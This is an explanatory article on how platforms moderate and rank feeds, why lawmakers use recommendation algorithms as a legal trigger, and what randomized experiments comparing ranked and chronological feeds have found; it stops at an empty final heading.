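# Recommendation algorithms as a legal trigger for regulating online platforms

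## How platforms moderate posts and rank feeds

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender system, is software that selects or orders the items a user sees on an online service. Social media companies use them to build their main feeds. Many recent online-safety laws, including those in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia, impose duties on platforms because they use recommendation algorithms, and impose lighter duties or none on services that show posts in chronological order. In these laws, using a recommendation algorithm is a legal trigger, meaning a fact about a service that makes a law or restriction apply, or removes an immunity.

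Whether that test is sensible depends partly on what the software does. Content moderation covers a platform's decisions to remove, label, restrict or demote what users post. Demotion means showing a post to fewer people, or lower in the feed, without removing it. Ranking determines which of the remaining posts a particular user sees, and in what order. Moderation and ranking are separate activities in theory but overlap in the software, and this overlap causes much of the legal trouble.

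### From report to removal

Moderation starts when a person or a program flags a post. The most familiar way is a user report, in which a user picks a reason from a menu and the post goes into a queue. Few removals on the short-video app TikTok now seem to begin this way. TikTok removed 1,192,526 videos in South Africa in the first quarter of 2026, 99.6% of them before anyone had reported them, according to company figures carried by IT-Online.

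Software does most of the detection, by either matching or prediction, a distinction that *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) takes from earlier research. For matching, a platform keeps a list of hashes, short digital fingerprints computed from files that someone has already identified as illegal or infringing. It computes a hash for each upload and checks whether it is on the list. Platforms find terrorist and copyrighted material largely in this way. Matching works well for files that people share repeatedly, but it can't detect a file that nobody has seen before. Repeated sharing is common. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent the US clearing house for child exploitation reports more than 2 million reports about shared or re-shared abuse images and videos, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

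Companies fill that gap with classifiers, which are models trained on posts that people have already labeled as violating or permitted. A classifier estimates the probability that a new post breaks a particular rule. The company sets two thresholds, and the software acts alone on posts above the higher one, sends posts between the two to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest up. Hate speech is more likely to need human review because much depends on context. Companies have also begun to use large language models for this work. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits them with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence, as Meta measures it, is roughly the share of views that land on violating posts.

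Human reviewers handle what remains, and their number has fallen. TikTok told EU regulators in August 2026 that it had 3,738 moderators for the region, Social Media Today reported, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

Finally, the platform removes the post, puts a label or warning screen on it, restricts it in some other way, demotes it in the feed, or leaves it alone. The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires the platform to send the affected user a statement of reasons. Papaevangelou and Votta list demotion among the decisions these statements cover, so EU law already treats demotion as moderation.

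### How much, and how much of it by machine

Online platforms must file those statements in a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, its front page showed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

Neither number is a good measure of moderation on social media. The total includes online shops, and *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a site that compiles the register's data, puts Google Shopping's product delistings alone at hundreds of millions a month. Two of the three most common violations in the register concern unsafe products and consumer information. The automated share is unreliable because platforms fill in the form differently. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports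 that X (formerly Twitter) filed no automated decisions, though its own transparency reports described some automation, and that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their own documents but none in the register. Those comparisons come from the register's early period, and platforms may have changed how they file since.

The 43% is almost certainly too low for the big social networks, since company reports show a much higher share. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Worldwide, it removed 184 million videos in the first quarter, 178 million of them (97%) automatically. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements that eight very large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024, and found that machines had enforced the vast majority of the decisions reported.

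### Why small error rates matter

Automation on this scale turns small error rates into large numbers of mistakes. On a hypothetical platform, users publish 100 million posts a day, and 1% of them break a rule. The platform's classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts.

| | Posts per day | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1,000,000 | 950,000 (correct flags) | 50,000 (misses) |
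| Permitted | 99,000,000 | 990,000 (false flags) | 98,010,000 |

Of the classifier's 1,940,000 flags, 51% fall on posts that broke no rule, even though the classifier sounds accurate. Permitted posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching nearly all the violations. The share of wrong flags rises as violations get rarer, and would exceed nine in ten if only 0.1% of posts broke a rule and the error rates stayed the same.

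A company can raise its threshold so that the classifier flags fewer permitted posts, but it will then miss more violations. It can also send doubtful cases to human reviewers. In the example, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be correct. For comparison, Meta reports that its enforcement precision, the share of its actions that were correct, averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

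A company's error rate looks much lower when it is measured against all posts rather than only the posts the company removed. Meta has also stated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But users produce hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of each hundred billion is 100 million, so Meta could still have wrongly removed a very large number of items. To interpret a platform's accuracy claim, readers need to know whether it counts errors per post or per removal.

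Appeals provide outside evidence of moderation errors, but the sample is skewed because users mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. Since the DSA gave people in the EU a right to challenge moderation decisions, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, equal to just under 5% of the number it removed. The imaginary platform is small compared with TikTok, whose removals came to about 0.5% of uploads, which implies about 400 million new videos a day.

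Companies have a reason to demote a post when they are unsure whether it breaks a rule. Suppose a classifier estimates a 60% chance that it does. Removing the post then has a 40% chance of being a mistake, and leaving it up has a 60% chance. Moving it down the feed, which platforms do through the ranking system, limits the damage in either case.

### How a ranked feed works

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes four stages of a recommender system, drawing on Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation first removes posts that break the rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each candidate, and re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to stop one author from filling it.

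X offers the most detailed public example. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reported in August 2026 that the company had published the code behind its "For You" feed, including the filters for problematic content. X says the system ranks posts from accounts the user follows together with posts it finds elsewhere on the network. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a single request through that code. The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. For each one, a model makes about sixty predictions about the viewer, including how likely they are to like the post, reply, copy the link, mute the author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Fifty posts remain, and the viewer sees about 35 of them after further checks.

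In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The following example uses those weights and invented predictions to score two posts for one viewer. Post A comes from a large news account that the viewer follows. Post B comes from a friend of the viewer, and they follow each other.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
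|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Copy link | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Score | | | 0.35 | | 0.27 |

The news post, Post A, ranks first with a score of 0.35. If the platform raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 only when the viewer and author follow each other, the reply term for the friend's post, Post B, rises from 0.20 to 0.80. Post B's total score reaches 0.87, which moves it above Post A, even though the posts and the predictions about the viewer are unchanged. X made this adjustment in 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reported the change in July in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, and the published code contains the extra 15 points.

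According to JOPR, these weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to have any effect. When the code came out, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

The algorithm then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score. Another step spreads out similar posts.

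The company can change any of these numbers at any time. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December 2026 thread by Mick, who reads each release, tracked the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap from −43.2 in August through three intermediate values to −55.72, while the weight on a like was 0.708. The company can also change which signals it uses. The formula Twitter first published in 2023 apparently did not use predicted dwell time, the seconds a user spends on a post, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted this with approval. The 2026 code gives each predicted second a small positive weight. A law that describes a ranking system by its signals and weights may therefore be out of date within weeks.

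### From time order to behavioural prediction

Some feeds work differently from X's. The simplest put the newest posts on top, using only their timestamps. Old-fashioned message boards do this, and all their readers see the same list. A feed can also sort by popularity, using everyone's votes or likes. This calculation pushes some posts ahead of others, but it uses no information about the person reading.

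The kind of chronological feed that matters for most of these laws shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Users see different feeds because they deliberately chose to follow different accounts, and they can undo those choices.

Some platforms rank feeds by predicting users' behaviour. *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design* (2026), a primer for American judges by Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, describes a loop in which the platform collects data on the user, compares that data with patterns across millions of other people, builds a feed from the resulting predictions and uses the user's reaction as new data. The data include pauses, scroll speed and rewatching, which the software treats as signs of preference even when they are accidental. Lawyers call this profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's interests or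 behaviour. A personalised feed is one that selects or orders posts using information about the particular user.

Real products mix these methods. X's main feed includes posts from followed accounts but orders them by prediction, and another service could show only posts from followed accounts and sort them by popularity. Each statute has to define which of these combinations it covers, and the definitions vary.

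### Demotion runs on the same machinery

The scoring example left out the negative weights. Suppose the model also estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report Post A. A report has a weight of −234, so this lowers the post's score by 0.23, from 0.35 to 0.12. Post A now ranks below the friend's post even under the original weights, although no moderator has looked at it and it has broken no rule.

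Platforms put their own policies into the sum in the same way. In the simplified formula that Brown reproduces, a predicted share earns a post up to 10 points, while the estimated probability that the post is clickbait costs it up to 10, low-quality news up to 7 and a fake account up to 6. A post with a 40% clickbait estimate therefore loses 4 points, exactly what a 40% chance of a share would have brought it. X has a newer version of the idea. According to Mick, it labels posts that fish for replies, and by its own description it then ignores predicted replies when ranking them. Had Post B carried that label, it would have kept 0.07 of its 0.87 points. (One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty is live.)

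A legal rule against ranking can therefore also be a rule against some moderation. If a law requires strict time order, the company has no ranking score to lower. It can still remove a doubtful post, label it or leave it where it is, but it can't keep the post up and reduce its reach by ranking it lower. The error arithmetic above shows how many doubtful posts there are. Some governments themselves rely on limiting a post's reach without removing it. X's code contains a filter, written for Brazilian electoral law, that takes certain posts out of recommendations during the 2026 elections and treats posts from followed accounts differently.

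Moderation and ranking overlap only partly. At X, a separate visibility system decides whether a post may appear at all, and it would still work without ranking. It applies 26 fewer checks when the viewer follows the author, on the reasoning that wrongly hiding a post matters more when the user asked to see it. A feed made up only of followed accounts would therefore presumably get the lighter screening. It would also have less need for demotion, since the system would no longer recommend strangers' posts.

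Which estimates a company can use to rank posts depends on what the law forbids. A rule that bars only the use of personal data would still allow a clickbait estimate, which is the same for every reader. It would not allow the predicted chance that a given viewer will report the post, because that depends on the viewer's history. If posts must appear in strict time order, neither estimate can affect the ranking. Lawmakers can write an exception for moderation, but they then have to say which score reductions count as moderation and which only reflect the company's preferences.

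### What a legal trigger can do

Suppose a small hobby forum that has always listed posts by date adds a "recommended for you" box, which it fills by tracking what each member reads. A law could use that change as a trigger in three different ways.

A law can cover a service because the service uses a recommendation algorithm. If a forum adds a box of recommended posts, such a law then covers the whole forum and imposes duties that may have nothing to do with recommendations, such as publishing reports or checking users' ages. The forum can avoid the law by removing the box, even if the activity that worried lawmakers was happening in its private messages.

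The trigger can instead define the practice that the law restricts. The forum may then have to hide the box from children or let members turn it off, while the dated list stays the same. The wording matters most in this case because it determines how much the forum may still demote posts.

The trigger can instead remove a platform's immunity. Many countries give platforms intermediary immunity, which protects them from liability for what their users post. In the United States, this protection comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. A law or court ruling can withdraw it for posts the platform recommends. The forum could then still run its recommendation box however it chose, but a member harmed by a recommended post could sue, and would still have to prove a claim. For the illustrative platform with 50,000 misses a day, legal exposure would depend on how many of those posts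 its ranking system recommended.

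## Why lawmakers moved from individual posts to the feed

Governments trying to reduce harmful material online used to focus on the material itself. Australia's online-safety law, first passed in 2015, relied heavily on removing harmful posts. An official review has since found that approach insufficient, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). From about 2019, some lawmakers began writing rules for the feed instead. They had several reasons, which do not all support the same kind of law.

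### The early bills in Congress

In October 2019, Republican senator John Thune introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act with two co-sponsors from each party. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2019), covered ranking systems that used data about users that they had not expressly supplied for that purpose. Search terms and followed accounts counted as supplied, but browsing history and the platform's inferences did not. Platforms using such a system would have had to tell users about it and give them an icon for switching to a version without it.

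Thune presented the Filter Bubble Transparency Act as a privacy measure. In a speech (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2019), he pointed out that Twitter already let people switch to a chronological timeline, and conceded that ranking helps someone with 1,000 tweets to read. The bill never left committee (LegiScan, 2019). Thune reintroduced it in June 2021, Ripon Advance reported, and it again failed to become law.

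Two House Democrats, Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo, proposed a harsher consequence a year after Thune's first attempt. Their bill, the *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2020), would have removed Section 230 immunity in certain civil-rights and terrorism lawsuits if a platform's algorithm had ranked or recommended material directly relevant to the claim. It exempted search results and any order that a reasonable user could recognise at a glance, such as newest first or alphabetical. Thune's bill would have let a platform rank posts by a hidden quality score that was the same for everyone, because the score used no personal data, but under the House bill the platform could have lost its immunity for doing so. The House bill died in committee. A 2021 version also died in committee, according to LegiScan, although it had 37 co-sponsors, all Democrats by ProPublica's count.

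The idea gained force in October 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed internal company documents, testified to the Senate. In testimony quoted by The Markup, she said that if the law made Facebook responsible for its ranking decisions, "I think they would get rid of engagement-based ranking". Her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) was more cautious, warning that changes to Section 230 "will not be sufficient" and giving priority to outside researchers' access to company data.

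Congress took up the liability idea within two weeks. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, sponsored the *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021*. It would have removed immunity when a personalised recommendation materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury. The committee held a hearing in December, but the bill went no further.

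A later proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act, came closest to passing. It would impose a duty of care, legally requiring platforms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and would limit features that prolong children's use. The Senate passed a package containing it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 (Burke, Lee and King, *KOSA's Path Forward*, 2024). It then stalled in the House, where opponents feared it would lead to censorship. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and in July 2026 the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn were still exploring a compromise, according to The Daily Signal.

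### Staying away from content

States moved faster. In 2024 New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act, which bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without parental consent. The term covers feeds of user posts chosen using data about the user or device, with some exceptions. In the New York State Senate's *Governor Hochul Signs Gounardes and Rozic's Landmark Child Internet Safety Legislation*, the sponsors say they left content alone because regulating it is "legally complicated", often ends up in court and misses the root cause. Nancy Skinner, who sponsored California's nearly identical bill, blamed "existing federal law that ties our hands" in Fast Company's *We're about to glimpse life on the other side of algorithms* and added, "I can't touch content".

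A rule about how a feed selects posts applies to every post, so no official has to decide which ones are harmful. Such a rule may also be easier to defend in court. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that design laws may face less demanding constitutional review if they are neutral about content.

Civil-liberties groups have replied that this neutrality is superficial. The *2023–2024 Legislative Memorandum* (2024) from the NYCLU, the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, called the targeted features "a proxy for the objectionable content the state can't restrict". The state had justified the bill by citing depression and self-harm among teenagers. According to the memorandum, the bill restricted all ranked posts, most of them innocuous, to reach a few troubling subjects. Children could still search for those subjects and share what they found with each other.

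How much this objection matters depends on the harm. A child who can't stop scrolling has the same problem whether the videos are about cooking or self-harm, and a rule on ranking addresses that problem directly. If the worry is what the child sees, the rule is an indirect and rather imprecise way of regulating content.

The liability bills are harder to defend on this ground. Pallone said in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2021) that the Section 230 proposals "do not directly restrict the content that platforms make available". That was accurate, but a court hearing an injury claim under his bill would have had to examine the recommended post and its effect on the person who saw it. NetChoice, a technology trade association, had already warned that the Malinowski bill would make sites take down legitimate speech to keep their immunity.

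Australia has no First Amendment, but its government reasons in much the same way. In September 2026 it released a draft Digital Duty of Care and faced questions about censorship. Communications minister Anika Wells replied at a press conference that the draft concerned "the systems and the tools and the features that cause harm" (Australian Government transcript). She compared it to safety standards for cars, food and appliances. But the draft also lists kinds of content from which platforms must protect children, including pornography and material that promotes eating disorders. Michael Davis, a research fellow writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), expects those lists to keep platforms focused on removing content.

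### Responsibility for what a platform promotes

Pallone argued that Section 230 should be limited because recommending a post is the platform's own act. He said platforms "are not passive bystanders" and called building an algorithm that promotes extremism "a conscious choice" (Next TV, *New Section 230 Bill Would Target 'Malicious' Algorithms*). Haugen made the same point when she told senators that platforms have "100 percent control over their algorithms" (Benton Institute, *Facebook Hearing*).

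Pallone's example came from a lawsuit against a video-chat service that had paired a young girl with a middle-aged man, who blackmailed her into sending sexual images. Because the service had made the match itself, the case for holding it responsible did not depend on anything a user had posted.

Most recommendations are less clear-cut, because staff at a company like X set the weights in the ranking formula but don't pick a particular post for a particular person. Chronological order is also a design choice, and the company controls it just as fully. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, added that services recommend articles, products and running routes because users find the suggestions useful.

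Pallone's bill included a knowledge requirement, but on its most natural reading, the platform only had to know, or have reason to know, that it was making a personalised recommendation, not that the post was dangerous. Any company with a personalised feed knows that it personalises, so the injury requirement would have been the main limit on lawsuits.

### Compulsive use and the spread of harmful posts

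Lawmakers also argue that ranking for engagement itself causes harm. Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes how in *Recommender Systems* (2026). Systems that rank for engagement rarely distinguish good attention from bad. If someone replies angrily to a hateful video, that counts as engagement, and the system may show them similar videos and show the original to others. Creators who notice this have a reason to make their posts more inflammatory. The regulator also reports that some platforms recommend posts promoting disordered eating to people who engage with recovery content.

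The claim about compulsive use rests instead on unpredictable rewards. Robert Diab, a law professor writing in Policy Options, compares feeds to slot machines, which keep people playing because the next win might come at any moment. In March 2026, the Australian Government likewise described the recommender systems covered by its minimum-age law as "designed to be addictive and provide constant dopamine hits". It said the law should stay focused on features that "drive addictive behaviour and pose the greatest risk of harm".

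Politicians have claimed more than their evidence supports. The New York sponsors wrote that algorithmic feeds "have been shown to be addictive", but in the next sentence they cited only a correlation with more time online and worse mental health. The eSafety Commissioner is more careful, writing that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay "may encourage" compulsive use. A correlation cannot show whether ranking causes the harm, so researchers have run experiments comparing ranked and chronological feeds.

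Even if feeds do cause compulsive use, personalised ranking may be only part of the reason. Diab also blames notifications, popularity metrics and viral posts. Australia's March 2026 rules reflect this wider view. A service without a recommender system can still meet their feature test if it reserves infinite scroll, like counts or disappearing posts for logged-in users. Because a chronological feed can also scroll endlessly, these rules fit a concern about compulsive use better than a law that covers only personalised ranking.

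### Too many posts to judge one by one

On a large platform, even an accurate classifier makes a huge number of mistakes. The Australian review concluded that a system built around removing material could no longer handle the scale and complexity of online harm. The eSafety Commissioner says detection software has difficulty detecting intent and coded language, and users often don't report the harmful content they see.

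Some harm comes from seeing many similar posts, so better software would not solve the whole problem. Several hundred posts about dieting in a row could hurt a teenager with an eating disorder, even if each post is harmless on its own and breaks no rule. A moderator who checked each post separately would approve them all. The feed determines how many of them the teenager sees, which is probably the best reason for regulating it.

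If moderators can't keep up with the number of posts, that is a weaker reason to require time-ordered feeds than to require companies to make their ranking safer. Time order leaves moderators with just as many posts to check and rules out demoting any of them. The Australian review leaned toward safer ranking, recommending a duty to prevent foreseeable harm from a service's design, including its recommender systems.

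### Sparing small services

A test based on algorithms seems to separate large commercial platforms from hobby forums without a count of users. *Social media minimum age restrictions* (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026) explains that a service with none of the features listed in Australia's rules falls outside the minimum-age law, even if most people would call it social media. The sponsors of New York's law similarly said that it affects only platforms that recommend material using data collected from users, and named Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube.

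Many smaller sites also personalise content. EFF warned that Pallone's bill would cover the knitting site Ravelry, the board-game site BoardGameGeek and running apps such as Strava. The early bills all added size limits, evidently because their drafters did not trust the algorithm test to exclude small services. The 2020 House bill exempted services with 50 million or fewer monthly users, its 2021 successor lowered that limit to 10 million, and Pallone's bill set it at 5 million. Thune's exemption required a company to be small in staff, revenue and the number of people whose data it handled.

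A law triggered by recommendation algorithms would not cover an old-fashioned message board, even though the board may host worse material than a large platform does.

### What would be lost without ranking

Technology companies' allies argue that ranking keeps large services usable and safe. Chamber of Progress (2024), an industry group, told New York's leaders that the SAFE for Kids Act would ban algorithms that filter out hate speech and harassment. It cited a survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media as evidence that teenagers value curated feeds. But Common Sense Media supported the law, and its chief executive praised New York's leaders when the governor signed it.

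The eSafety Commissioner, a regulator, accepts part of the industry's case against chronological feeds. These feeds reward accounts that post constantly, can expose users to more abuse and untrustworthy content, and may show people less from their own network. But the Commissioner rejects the idea that platforms must choose between time order and ranking for engagement. Platforms could instead give more weight to surveys and "show less" taps, or favour posts that appeal across social groups.

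This makes personal data an awkward legal trigger. A system that ranks for long-term preferences needs information about the user, just as one that ranks for watch time does. Thune's bill would have let a platform follow preferences that users had saved for the purpose, but not infer what else they might want. A company that replaced an engagement-driven algorithm with a better one could therefore have faced the same obligations as before.

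### Changing the business model or the data rules

EFF agreed with Haugen that Facebook needed reining in, but thought Congress had picked the wrong target. It wanted a strong privacy law, more competition, and interoperability, which would let people on different services communicate. It also wanted the government to consider breaking Facebook up. The case for this approach is that platforms rank for engagement because they sell advertising and hold the data to predict what will keep people watching. EPIC, a privacy group, also blames the profit motive, but favours regulating design to counter it.

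Rules on data and rules on feeds can work together. New York enacted its feed law alongside a Child Data Protection Act, which restricts the use of under-18s' personal data for advertising. But a restriction limited to advertising would not affect ranking, since a platform could still use a child's pauses and taps to choose the next video. More competition might not help much either if the new services also depended on advertising and needed to hold people's attention.

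A proposed Irish law, the *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2026*, would ban recommender algorithms on video-sharing platforms for users who are under 18 or whose age is unknown. For adults, it would restrict algorithms that rely on profiling or sensitive personal data.

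## What experiments show about ranked and chronological feeds

Lawmakers who regulate ranked feeds assume that ranking causes some of the harm people suffer on social media. Researchers can test this by assigning users at random to different feeds and comparing the groups. The results depend on which harm the researchers measure and whether users switch to a ranked feed or away from one.

### The 2020 election experiment

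The best-known early test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move randomly chosen users to a chronological feed while others kept the ranked one. The experiment ran from October to December with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, who had all agreed to take part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

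Users on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both. Uncivil and hateful posts became less common on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Untrustworthy content increased in the chronological feed because Meta's ranking system demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explained. A chronological feed cannot demote them.

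Researchers disagree about what the experiment showed on echo chambers. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) describes the ranked feed as showing people more content from like-minded sources. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* cites a result in the supplementary material that ranking reduced exposure to political content from such sources. Both could be right, since the second result covers only political content.

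### Time spent

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that ranking keeps people on an app longer. The largest was on an Indian app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with the company to give 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of random posts, while 6 million kept the personalised one. Over a month, time on the app fell by 35% in the random group, or about five minutes a day among active users who watched Hindi content.

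In small trials on TikTok and Douyin, its Chinese counterpart, people whose feeds became less personalised used the apps less. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week on their normal feed and then a week on a less personalised one. In the second week they used the app less often and for less time, and felt more in control but enjoyed it less. The study had no control group, so something else about the second week could explain part of the change. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some Douyin users to turn personalisation off for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Those who turned personalisation off used Douyin less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who stopped using the app showed no significant change in usage afterwards, and their mental health was worse.

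On X, the effect was smaller. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching to the ranked feed raised an engagement index by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary. Switching away from it lowered the index by 0.06, too little to rule out chance. A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed would have raised engagement in about a third of the months covered. It counted a user as following an account only if they had reposted it in the previous month, which is a rough substitute for real follow lists.

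Personalisation probably matters more on video apps because many of their users don't build a list of accounts to follow. Without personalisation, Kalra's participants saw random videos, whereas people on X still saw posts from accounts they had chosen.

People may spend less time on a non-personalised feed because it is duller, so a drop in use does not prove that the personalised version was compulsive. The TikTok participants did enjoy the non-personalised feed less. They also felt more in control, which is stronger evidence of compulsion, though it comes from only 88 people.

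### Hostile and untrustworthy posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined what ranking promotes by comparing two feeds for the same people. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

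The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the reader's political opponents. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones and more hostile than about 59%. Readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

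Participants said they slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

The researchers also re-sorted tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting selection was less angry and hostile, mainly because it removed tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has suggested giving user surveys more weight in ranking. On this evidence, that could make feeds calmer but also more one-sided.

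The audit captured each feed only once, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. Algorithms also influenced its chronological feed, since people often find accounts to follow through recommendations.

Gauthier and colleagues collected similar data on X by saving the first 100 posts in each of the two feeds for several hundred participants. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Switching X to chronological order would therefore have restored a lot of news, whereas on Facebook the switch increased untrustworthy content. The same legal rule can have opposite effects on two platforms because the companies demote different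 kinds of content.

In India, Kalra looked at posts that attacked or threatened the country's Muslim minority. Users on the random feed saw 27% fewer of them, but they also saw 14% fewer posts of any kind. The average user in the control group saw 247 posts a month, of which about 19 (7.7%) attacked or threatened Muslims. The reported drops imply about 14 out of 212 (6.5%) in the random group. So the share of these posts fell by only about 15%, and the rest of the 27% drop came from people using the app less.

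The average also combines opposite changes, since users who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer, while those who had seen the fewest saw 13 a month instead of 10. People on the random feed were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other platforms. A chronological feed would probably protect people less than the random feed did from hateful accounts they had chosen to follow, because it would keep showing them posts from those accounts.

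### Political opinions and hostility

When the X experiment began, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure both what happened when people switched to the ranked feed and what happened when they left it. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that chance alone would rarely produce.

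| Outcome | Joining the ranked feed | Leaving the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

People who joined the ranked feed moved toward conservative positions, and people who left it did not move back. A small sample does not explain the second result, because it came from a comparison of about three times as many people as the first. The researchers think the results differed because people who joined began following conservative activists and kept following them. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

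This may also explain why the 2020 experiment found no change in attitudes. Most Facebook users had been on a ranked feed for years, which would have shaped which accounts they followed. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and the results come from one platform in one summer.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation, meaning how much people dislike supporters of the other party. Two other experiments reduced it by changing what the ranking favoured instead of turning the ranking off.

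In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week before the 2024 election. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more for others. People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects were only just distinguishable from zero. The first group also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

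*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 participants. On average, the new systems narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and rose by 19 seconds on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing or knowledge of the news. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effects.

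Two of the five systems reduced polarisation when the researchers analysed them separately. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news stories matched to each user's interests. A law requiring strict time order would rule out both, while a law against using personal data might rule out only the second.

### If everyone's feed changed

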